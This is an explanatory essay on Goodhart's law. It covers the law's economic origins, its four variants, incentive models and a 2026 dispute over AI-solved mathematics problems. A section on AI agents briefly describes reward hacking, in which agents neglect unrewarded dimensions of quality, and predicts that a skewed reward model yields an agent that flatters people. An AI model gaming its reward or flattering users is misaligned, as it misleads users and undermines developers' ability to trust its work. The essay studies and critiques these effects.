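# Goodhart's law: what goes wrong when a proxy metric is optimised in place of a broader goal

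## What it means to target a proxy

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people use the measure to pursue the goal. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Other writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals, executive pay and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most people know it in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

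A company board choosing a new chief executive wants someone who will run the firm well, which includes making sound investments, developing products that customers will still want in ten years, keeping staff and producing honest accounts. The directors can see none of this on the day they choose. They instead judge candidates by their manner in an interview, their reputation in the industry and the recent results of their last company, and hope that a candidate who does well on these will also manage well.

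The board's goal is to have the firm run well. Manner, reputation and recent results are proxies, measurable quantities that the board uses in place of that goal. A proxy becomes a target when someone is rewarded for raising it or when a search process maximises it. A bonus tied to the share price makes the share price a target for the executive. A headhunter told to find the most impressive interviewee in the country makes manner a target too, even if no candidate knows it. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the board rewards or selects for the proxy. The board applies more of it by screening five hundred candidates instead of five, or by offering a bonus worth ten years' salary instead of one month's. When a developer trains an AI system to get a high score, longer training has the same effect.

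Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, put this into symbols. Let *s* be a possible state of affairs, here the firm under one candidate. *G(s)* is its value to the board, which the board cannot observe, and *M(s)* is its score on the proxy. The board admits only states with *M(s)* ≥ *c*, and raising the threshold *c* raises the optimisation pressure. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between *G* and *M* to collapse. The effect's importance depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they consider the problem especially serious for AI.

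### Part, sign and early result

A proxy can be one part of the goal. A firm's owners want this year's profit for its own sake, but running the firm well also has omitted dimensions, which are parts of the goal that profit does not measure, such as the condition of the machinery or the trust of the staff.

A proxy can also be a visible sign that tends to accompany the goal. The directors pay for a confident manner only because they believe that good managers tend to have it. The manner is not part of good management, and they would not pay for it if they could observe directly how well someone manages.

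A proxy can also be an early result that tends to precede the goal. The board cannot wait ten years to learn whether it chose well, so it looks at the first year's share price. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes the same difficulty in education, where life satisfaction and informed citizenship take decades to appear, so schools use grades and completion rates instead. He warns against chaining such measures together, because even if the first correlates with the second and the second with the third, the first and third may not correlate. For example, height and coordination both correlate with skill at basketball, yet tall people tend to be less well coordinated.

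One number can relate to the goal in more than one of these ways. Quarterly earnings are part of what a company's owners want, and they are also an early result that the owners use to forecast later earnings. An executive who cuts the research budget raises the quarter's earnings but may make them a less reliable guide to later ones.

### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s, economists at the Bank of England used equations to estimate how much money people and firms would hold under given conditions. One of them, Price, concluded that these equations were accurate enough to be a useful guide for monetary policy. Hacche then re-examined that finding in light of newer experience in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

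In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more manageable intermediate target. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a total such as cash plus bank deposits) that had shown the most stable relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed worst for exactly those aggregates the authorities had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes.

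Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited empirical observation. The caution is fair, since a few countries in a few turbulent years are thin support for a law. He also compares it with the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships seen under the old policy are a poor guide to the new one. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that argument and is rather more general, because authorities who have set a target also want to show that they have met it. They may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation when they notice it. A board that has publicly tied its reputation to a new chief executive's first-year results has the same reason not to examine the accounts too closely.

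Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in the same period, and Manheim believes he did so first. Campbell argued that the more weight a social indicator such as a crime figure or test score carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". According to Manheim, Campbell saw participants exploiting a metric, while Goodhart saw an inference about a system fail after the rules changed.

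Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published a paper on the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. A board does this when it pays for this year's profit but hopes for long-term investment. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. If they are right, a firm that rewards one thing while hoping for another has not necessarily made a mistake.

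The popular wording came last, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the audit of British universities. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it reveals about any particular student.

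Strathern's sentence is broader than Goodhart's, and Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that the change lost something. Goodhart was writing about a statistical regularity, an observed link between an intermediate quantity and the thing the authorities cared about. He was not warning against targets in general. A thermostat measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what it controls. A campaign against smallpox can target the number of infections without making that number a bad guide to its progress. Davies's follow-up post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, adds that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. On this reading, the law is a reason to target the thing itself rather than its correlates.

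A reader of the follow-up post objected that almost nobody measures the goal itself. A health service counts the smallpox cases it has detected, and it can lower that count by testing less. The objection is a good one, and it makes Davies's sharp distinction a matter of degree, though still a useful one. A count of detected cases is much closer to its goal than the money supply was to inflation. The board choosing a chief executive has to use a proxy that is far from its goal, because it cannot measure ten years of good management when it has to decide.

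### Four variants

Garrabrant first proposed, in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that the law covers at least four mechanisms, and his paper with Manheim develops them.

The regressional variant occurs because an imperfect proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also selects for a large error. Of a hundred candidates for a management job, the one who interviews best is probably a good manager who also had a good day, and will do somewhat worse in the job than the interview suggested.

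The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches values so unusual that the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary managers, more confidence may go with better decisions, but the most confident manager in the country may be someone who cannot take in bad news.

In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. If the board notices that successful chief executives speak well and sends its own to a speaking coach, the coaching will improve the chief executive's speeches but not their decisions.

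In the adversarial variant, another party with different aims exploits the chooser's reliance on the proxy. A candidate who knows that boards look at three years of results can cut maintenance for three years and move on before the machines fail.

The mechanisms often occur together but can be distinguished. The causal variant disappears if the board only picks among candidates and does nothing to change their scores. The extremal variant disappears if the goal and proxy follow a joint bell curve, even at extreme values. The regressional variant remains under both conditions, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that it occurs with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four, because the candidate with the highest score is still the one expected to do best on the goal.

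Their paper also subdivides the variants. An extremal failure can come from a formula that fits ordinary cases but omits terms that matter only at the extremes, or from a real change of regime, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can register. A causal failure can occur without any misunderstanding, as when a planner with a correct model of wind speeds builds so many windmills that the wind changes. The adversarial cases include the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

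*Goodhart Taxonomy* names the adversarial variant as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. Manheim later described the law as a breakdown in inference after a change of rules, which suggests something less deliberate. Goodhart mentions both ordinary changes of behaviour and manipulation, so his account is compatible with both readings.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the taxonomy's regressional variant is not Goodhart's law. If taller people are on average better at basketball, and this holds at every height, a coach who selects on height will miss the best player because height is an imperfect guide to ability, but selecting on it has not made it a worse one. The post would reserve the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error, though it concedes that people may underestimate how large the error is even when the correlation is high.

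The critic has the better case on the wording, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Suppose candidates who score 90 tend to perform at 80, and those who score 85 tend to perform at 77. The board will be disappointed in either candidate, but it should still hire the one who scored 90. The regressional effect still matters if the board sets the salary by the score, because it will pay for a performance of 90 and typically get 80.

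The other complaint is that "adversarial" is too broad. It covers both an executive who inflates reported earnings and one who responds honestly to a badly designed bonus scheme, although a board would treat the two quite differently. The post suggests dividing the category by how the incentive goes wrong: the highest reward may be for the wrong outcome, the reward may lead the agent in the wrong direction along the way, or the agent may control the information on which the reward depends. Manheim replied under the post that he and Garrabrant had acknowledged that this category was less clear than the others. He has since argued that failures involving several parties are the same failures that occur with a single party, but caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination.

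### When a proxy stops helping and when it does harm

Manheim and Garrabrant describe over-optimisation as the point at which further optimisation becomes "ineffective or harmful". In a weak Goodhart effect, optimising the proxy further no longer helps the goal. The board interviews another two hundred people and finds someone even more impressive, but gets a manager no better than before. In a strong Goodhart effect, also called proxy failure, further optimisation harms the goal, and the more impressive candidate is a worse manager than the one the board would have hired after a shorter search.

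An artificial example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* shows how optimising a proxy can go from helping the goal to harming it without anyone cheating. The goal and proxy follow bell curves and are correlated, but a circular boundary limits which combinations can exist. If the boundary is 10 standard deviations from the centre and the correlation is 0.5, a candidate with a proxy score of 8 has an average goal value of about 4. A candidate with a score of 10 is on the edge of the circle, where the goal value can only be 0. For most of the search, higher scores bring better candidates. Near the limit, the boundary outweighs the correlation, and every further gain on the proxy lowers the goal value. Whether real cases behave like this depends on what happens at the extremes, including how common very large errors are, and there are exact results on that question.

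Rewarding a proxy can also harm the goal itself. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking them. If students respond with pointless questions, the number of questions stops being a good sign of learning. The pointless questions also take up lesson time, so the class may learn less than it did before the marks were introduced. Campbell's formulation covers both the corrupted indicator and the damaged process, whereas Strathern's sentence mentions only the measure.

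"Harm" here means a worse result than less pressure would have given. A board that selects too hard for confidence may still do better than one that chooses at random, in which case the remedy is a shorter search that keeps confidence among the criteria. The board cannot tell from the scores when to stop, because they keep rising in both the weak and the strong case.

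## When the metric covers only part of the goal

A proxy can measure one part of the goal perfectly and still do harm, because time, money and attention are limited. A chief executive who spends another hour on this quarter's earnings has one hour less for finding a successor or checking the state of the factories. If the board rewards only earnings, even an honest executive with correct accounts will tend to neglect the other work.

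### The best bonus can be zero

Economists studied this problem in employee pay long before AI researchers took it up. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) considered an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They showed that an employer can do best by paying no bonus for a measurable task.

Suppose a chief executive will work 40 hours a week for a flat salary and has no preference between tasks. The board asks for 20 hours on current sales and 20 on new products, but it can measure only the sales. The firm's value is the hours on sales multiplied by the hours on new products, so it is zero if either is neglected. Under the flat salary, the value is 20 × 20 = 400. If the board adds even a tiny bonus for sales, an hour on sales pays more than an hour on new products, so the executive moves all 40 hours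 to sales and perhaps works ten more. The value falls to 50 × 0 = 0. A larger bonus would only add more hours on sales, and the value would still be zero.

The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The executive must be willing to work without a bonus and must find the two tasks equally tiring, and the neglected task must be essential. If the executive enjoys developing products, a modest bonus for sales will draw only some hours away from that work and may be worth paying. Holmström and Milgrom also considered splitting the work, with one person doing the measurable tasks for a strong bonus and another doing the rest for a salary. A firm can do this with a sales director and a head of research, but not with a chief executive, whose job is to weigh sales against research.

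Baker (1992) argued in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that when a measure matches the goal imperfectly, how strong a bonus should be depends on how an extra hour of effort affects both the measure and the goal. A firm's earnings are a poor target if the actions that raise them most are not the ones that most raise its long-run value, even if earnings and value have risen and fallen together for years because both follow the economy.

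Suppose each unit of an executive's effort adds 3 to the goal and 1 to the measure in the weeks around a product launch, but 1 to the goal and 3 to the measure in the weeks before quarterly results. Effort *e* costs the executive *e*²/2, and the board pays *b* for each point on the measure. The executive then puts in effort *b* in a launch week and 3*b* in a results week. Over one week of each kind, the net gain, which is the gain to the goal minus the cost of the effort, is 6*b* − 5*b*². The best rate is *b* = 0.6, which gives a net gain of 1.8, whereas a measure that matched the goal exactly would allow a net gain of 5. At that rate, the executive still does only a fifth of the ideal amount of work in launch weeks and nearly twice the ideal amount in results weeks. The net gain falls to zero at *b* = 1.2, and above that rate the firm would do better to pay no bonus.

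A distorted measure usually justifies a weaker bonus, and justifies having no bonus only in special cases. Researchers have looked at whether people in hospitals, schools and firms divert effort towards what is measured.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that it is routinely impossible to specify everything that matters, whether for people or for AI systems. For a board, that would mean writing every dimension of good management into the contract. Listing them all is too costly, and some terms cost too much to enforce. Similarly, AI developers are limited to rewards they can get to work in training. On this view, there will always be a gap between reward and goal, and the designer's task is to do as well as possible despite it.

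### Why omitted dimensions fall to their floors

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model of an AI system that works for a person. The model applies equally well to an executive who works for a board.

The state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* numbers, one for each dimension the person cares about. The goal *G(s)* rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if a constraint function *C(s)*, which also rises with every dimension, is at most zero. Each dimension has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The proxy *M* depends on only *J* of the dimensions, where *J* is less than *L*, and rises with each of those. The system moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

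Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every dimension the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. To see why, suppose some omitted dimension, such as the trust of the staff, were still above that value. The system could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy, and then use those resources to improve a dimension that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the earlier state was not the maximum.

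The argument applies even when the measurement is accurate and the system isn't hostile to the person it serves. It also applies however much the person values trust, because the proxy doesn't include trust. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, however, that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". The lowest level an omitted dimension can reach might still be acceptable, or the dimension might be worth so little that giving it up is sensible.

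"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal is the sum of these four dimensions, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because these are the easiest to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, the goal improves at first, then levels off and falls. An even division would give each dimension 5, for a total of 20. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1. The simulation ends in a loss whichever two dimensions the designers choose.

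Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition under which such a loss is certain. For any level of the goal, the set of states that meet the cost limit and reach at least that level must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and is bounded in every direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the cost limit or is bad. They prove that this condition holds if and only if optimising any partial proxy eventually pushes the goal below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted dimension is low enough. The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of profit adds less to the goal for the resources it uses, until it is no longer worth what the firm gives up for it.

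The problem would disappear if optimising the proxy left everything it omits unchanged. If the executive could raise profit only in ways that didn't affect staff trust, machinery or anything else, any gain in profit would be a gain for the firm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this too, but they admit that it is hard to make a system avoid side effects on a large and unknown set of things. They also study changing the proxy as the work proceeds.

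### An example with two dimensions

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines the theorem with a small example. The goal is to maximise *x* + *y*. Neth suggests happiness and beauty, but *x* could equally be a firm's profit and *y* the trust of its staff. Resources limit the firm to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither number can fall below zero. Each extra unit of *x* or *y* takes twice the resources of the one before, so dividing resources between them produces a higher total. The total is highest, at about 6.64, when *x* and *y* are both about 3.32. Maximising *x* alone gives *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of about 4.25.

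Whether this leaves the firm worse off depends on where it started. If it started at (3, 3), it is worse off, because its total there was 6. The table shows one possible route, in which the firm uses up its spare resources before it starts to sacrifice trust.

| Step | Profit *x* | Trust *y* | Goal *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend all spare resources on profit | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
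| Cut trust to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cut trust to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Cut trust to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step is a real improvement. After that, profit still rises at every step, but each unit of trust given up adds less profit than the one before, and the last adds only 0.08.

A firm that starts at (2, 2) has a total of 4. It follows the same route through (4, 2), where its total is 6, and ends with a total of 4.25. It therefore suffers proxy failure, even though it ends slightly better off than if it had never pursued profit.

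Neth uses this starting point to criticise the compactness condition. The example satisfies the condition, but maximising the proxy does not leave the firm worse off than before, because the floor stops trust from falling below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees a loss only when floors are low enough, which may not be true in a given case.

Neth also objects that the condition excludes reasonable goals, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose no state is worth less than zero. Then every feasible state is worth at least zero, and the set of feasible states is unbounded, since the constraint alone does not stop any dimension from falling. As an example, Neth applies an S-shaped function to *x* + *y*, which keeps all states in the same order but confines their values between 0 and 1. The compactness condition now fails, although the best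 state and the location of the proxy's maximum are unchanged.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every state that is best for the goal, at least one omitted dimension is above its floor. Maximising the proxy pushes all omitted dimensions to their floors, so it cannot reach a best state. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, requires that some omitted dimension starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that dimension at its floor is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they were at the start. In the example, no state without trust is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if the starting state is (3, 3), with a total of 6, and fails if it is (2, 2), with a total of 4.

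Each condition has its own measure of damage. One is the best possible total minus the total at the proxy's maximum, which is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39. The board should find out about both dimensions and pursue the full goal if doing so would cost less than this. The other measure is the starting total minus the total at the proxy's maximum, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its own conclusion. It assumes that no amount of profit would make up for losing all of the staff's trust, and the theorem adds only that pursuing profit hard enough would lose it. But directors can judge whether the assumption is true of their firm by deciding whether the most profitable firm imaginable, with no trust left in it, would be worse than the firm they have. They can do this without putting a number on either, whereas they have no similar way to check the compactness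 condition.

These results describe where the process ends, and Neth acknowledges that they don't show how soon trouble begins. They also assume that the firm can always give up some of what the metric omits to gain more of what it measures. In practice, profit depends partly on trust, because distrustful employees leave or work badly. An executive who maximises profit will keep as much trust as profit requires, so only the trust beyond that is at risk.

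### Why a near miss is often harmless

Wentworth points out in *Constructing Goodhart* that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which maximising something close to the goal does worse than doing nothing. For instance, if the proxy is the goal plus unrelated error of roughly constant size, more optimisation still helps on average.

Wentworth's answer uses the old story of Soviet nail factories whose managers had to meet a quota for the number of nails, and so produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines raises the number without changing size or strength, so the number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to install. Changing the mould affects both number and size, so the number is a poor guide to which mould to use. Even so, a randomly chosen mould is as likely to make nails that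 are too big as too small. If they are too big, a smaller mould would improve both number and size.

Real factories rarely start from a random mould. They have usually made the changes that improve one thing and harm nothing else, because everyone agrees to those. The sales and quality departments argue over the rest. Economists call this position Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody can improve one dimension without worsening another. From there, every further increase in the number of nails reduces their size or strength. That may still be worthwhile in a factory that makes a few perfect nails, but if the managers keep pushing for more, they will pass the best balance and make the overall result worse.

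A reader of the post offered a version close to Neth's, with *x* + *y* as the goal and *x*² + *y*² = 2 as the limit. Maximising *x* moves the state from (1, 1) to about (1.41, 0), which lowers the goal from 2 to about 1.41. Wentworth replied that the limit should be an upper bound, so that some states leave resources unused. In those states, raising *x* improves the goal without lowering *y*, which is why anyone would adopt *x* as a proxy. The harm begins at the boundary, where all the resources are in use.

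Neth's two starting points differ in this way. At (2, 2) the firm uses 8 of its 20 units of resources, and at (3, 3) it uses 16. A profit target may therefore help a wasteful firm a lot and then harm it once the waste is gone. The early improvement would be real, but it would be poor evidence of what the next increase in the bonus will do.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a different answer to the puzzle, using a proxy that gives a little credit for something useful only as a means. Suppose that reaching the final goal earns 100 but is followed by a thousand steps that earn nothing, for an average of about 0.1 a step. The proxy also awards 5 for each step spent at an intermediate stage on the way. A system that maximises its average score will stay at the intermediate stage forever. Similarly, an executive with a small bonus for holding cash might never spend it on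 the investment the firm was saving for. The harm comes from a small error in the reward that the system can collect repeatedly, and it can occur even when the firm still has slack.

### AI agents with many tools

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economists' model to AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a search engine or a code editor. An agent's work has *N* dimensions of quality, but the developer's evaluation rewards only *K* of them. The agent has limited effort to divide among the *N* dimensions, with diminishing returns on each.

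Each dimension has a weight *w* in the developer's goal and, if the evaluation covers it, a weight *r* in the reward. The agent acts as if a covered dimension had weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and an omitted one had weight (1 − λ)*w*. Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward, rather than the developer's goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang's distortion index is a dimension's weight in the agent's behaviour divided by its weight in the goal. It is lowest for omitted dimensions, where it always equals 1 − λ. They prove that omitted dimensions never get more effort than they should, and that the result is worse than if the same effort were divided ideally.

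The index could be useful because a developer can inspect a reward model more directly than a board can inspect its own tastes. Before releasing the agent, the developer can calculate how strongly the score responds to each dimension and compare that with how much experts say each should count. For example, if human raters cannot easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward will give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the developer can use the index to predict that the agent will flatter people.

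Suppose two dimensions are equally important but the evaluation covers only one, with *w* and *r* both 1, λ = 0.5, and quality equal to the square root of effort. The index is 1 for the covered dimension and 0.5 for the omitted one, and the agent divides its effort 80 to 20 when it should divide it equally. The share of effort a dimension gets depends on how its index compares with the others, so Wang and Huang are wrong in general to treat an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort on a covered dimension and an index below 1 as a sign of too little. If *r* falls to 0.8, for example, the index of the covered dimension is 0.9, yet it still gets 76 percent of the effort. The harm is much smaller than the distortion, since an 80 to 20 split loses only about 5 percent of the value that an equal split would give.

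They also claim that the problem grows without bound as developers give agents more tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, such as whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one properly to the other. If all pairs interact, 10 tools bring 55 dimensions and 100 tools bring 5,050. A developer who can check five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55 with 10 tools, but only 500 of the 5,050 with 100.

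The fall in coverage depends on the assumption that a fixed share of all pairs of tools interact. Wang and Huang defend this by pointing out that if no tools interacted, there would be no reason to combine them. But tools can interact without a fixed share of all pairs doing so. If each tool interacts with only five others, regardless of the total, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and a budget that grows at the same rate can maintain coverage. Wang and Huang also assume that checking one more dimension always costs at least some fixed amount. A developer that used AI to write and run the checks might make that cost very low, which would delay the fall in coverage but not prevent it.

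Even when coverage does fall, harm does not necessarily increase. Wang and Huang cite their earlier proof to support the claim that it does, but that proof shows only that some loss occurs, not that the loss grows as coverage shrinks. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with all dimensions equally important and λ = 0.5. The loss is the share of value missing compared with the ideal division of effort.

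| Tools | Dimensions covered | Loss if each covered dimension earns a fixed reward | Loss if covered dimensions share a fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

If the reward for each covered dimension is fixed, the loss rises and then falls as the evaluation covers less of the work. It falls because an evaluation that covers almost nothing diverts little effort in total, and in the model the agent otherwise weighs everything as the developer would. The loss keeps growing only if the same total reward is concentrated on an ever smaller part of the work. That may well be the more realistic case, since a developer will probably train just as hard on whatever it can score, but it is a further assumption on which the claim depends.

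Wang and Huang also respond to the objection that a single overall score could judge the whole task. They argue that one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so *K* = 1. This changes the meaning of *K*, which in their proof counts the dimensions the reward takes into account. A single score can reflect all of them, and if it weighted them correctly, the agent would have no reason to neglect any. The practical difficulty is ensuring that the grader assesses every dimension that matters, which does not depend on how many scores it reports.

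They suggest giving the same AI model more and more tools and recording the quality of its work on dimensions that the evaluation omits, but they leave this experiment to future work. For now, their theoretical model supports the general warning that agents will neglect what developers do not reward, but not a forecast of how quickly the neglect will grow.

### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

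Mathematicians have recently been arguing over such a proxy. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize each (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that AI companies' race to solve famous problems harms the subject. One of them, Tao (2026), posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

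The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding". In the past, solving a famous problem almost always required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. A solved problem was therefore a reliable sign that understanding had grown. AI companies can now produce a solution without the rest of this process, and the medallists complain of hasty announcements that leave no time to write the work up properly, isolate the new methods or credit earlier authors.

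The theorem about omitted dimensions only partly fits this case. It applies when the proxy and the omitted dimensions draw on the same resources, but an AI company solves problems with its own computers and takes no time from mathematicians who are trying to understand something. Understanding would suffer if mathematicians had to spend their time checking many machine proofs, or if students stopped working on problems because they could no longer hope to solve them first. The medallists fear something like this when they write that mass production of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground", but they offer no measurements to support this forecast. They have better grounds for saying that a solved problem is no longer a reliable sign of new understanding, which would be a weak Goodhart effect.

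In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, questions whether solved problems are merely a proxy for understanding. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who work on problems in order to understand mathematics to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. For the second group, a solved problem is part of the goal, as profit is for a firm's owners. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but does not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that they have the wrong temperament.

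Other critics accept that understanding is the goal but hold the profession responsible for replacing it with a proxy. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, points out that universities have long counted papers and citations when they hire, and argues that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. Pachter makes a similar charge in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026). The medallists describe students and ideas as the profession's most precious resources, and Pachter replies that the profession has not treated them with great care. If these critics are right, effort had moved away from understanding well before AI could prove theorems, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts.

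People also disagree about how much it matters if understanding lags behind. Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind whose reply appears alongside Doğan's, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time, because mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand. For example, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, which no individual can fully absorb. Cohn (2026) disagrees in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, arguing that people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they cannot simply ask for the useful answers and leave out the explanations. Both points can be true. A mathematician can safely use a theorem without following its proof, but someone still has to understand the area well enough to recognise which theorem to use.

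Later events partly support the medallists on the quality of the work. OpenAI released more than 700 research papers on 6 October. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, says the papers contain some tremendous ideas but finds them "atrociously written", poor at attributing earlier work and in some cases wrong. A count of solved problems doesn't measure clear writing or fair credit. Calegari still thinks mathematicians should focus on how they hire, publish and train students, because they control those things and not the companies.

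In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have come up with an idea and why the question was worth asking. He concedes that they are harder to assess than proofs. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and he expects that nothing similar will ever exist for explanations. But a reader can check whether it is clear where each new idea in an explanation came from, and Sanderson thinks the answer is close enough to a yes or no for practical use.

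## Why the highest scorers disappoint

A measure that covers the whole goal can still mislead, because luck affects every score. The highest scorer usually turns out worse than the score suggested, even when nobody games the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The size of the errors and the frequency of extreme ones determine how much worse the highest scorer is, and whether a stricter search still helps.

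### The best of a hundred candidates

Let *M* = *G* + error, where *G* is how well a candidate would really run the firm. Count both from their averages, so that an average candidate has *G* = 0. Suppose for now that ability and error are independent and that each follows a bell curve, with variances *a* and *b*. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical value lies from the average.)

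A score of *m* can come from any combination of ability *g* and luck *m* − *g*. Large amounts of either are rare, and the probability of a given combination is proportional to exp(−*g*²/2*a*) × exp(−(*m* − *g*)²/2*b*), where *a* and *b* are the variances of ability and luck. This is highest where *g*/*a* = (*m* − *g*)/*b*, which gives *g* = *m* × *a*/(*a* + *b*). The distribution is symmetric about that point, so it is also the candidate's expected ability. The fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability, and it equals the square of the correlation ρ between score and ability. The expected value of the goal, here ability, is therefore ρ² times the score.

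If the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, 81 percent of a candidate's lead over the average is real, compared with only 9 percent if the correlation is 0.3. In both cases, candidates with higher scores are expected to do better on the goal, so the highest scorer is overrated but is still the best choice.

The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The winner's expected ability, also in standard deviations above average, is that score multiplied by the correlation between score and ability. It is about 0.75 if the correlation is 0.3, and about 2.3 if the correlation is 0.9. The table gives the winner's expected ability for searches of different sizes.

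| Candidates | Winner's score | Expected ability, correlation 0.9 | Expected ability, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.47 | 1.16 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates raises the top scorer's expected ability by less than the one before. The top scorer among 10,000 candidates on the weaker proxy has a lower expected ability than the top scorer among ten on the stronger one. A board with a poor interview should therefore improve the interview before it pays for a longer search.

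### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business analysis. An executive receives estimates of the value of several investments and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be right on average, but the highest is more likely to be too high than too low. If three investments are all worth nothing and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the executive gets an average of 0.85 less than expected. With thirty investments the average shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

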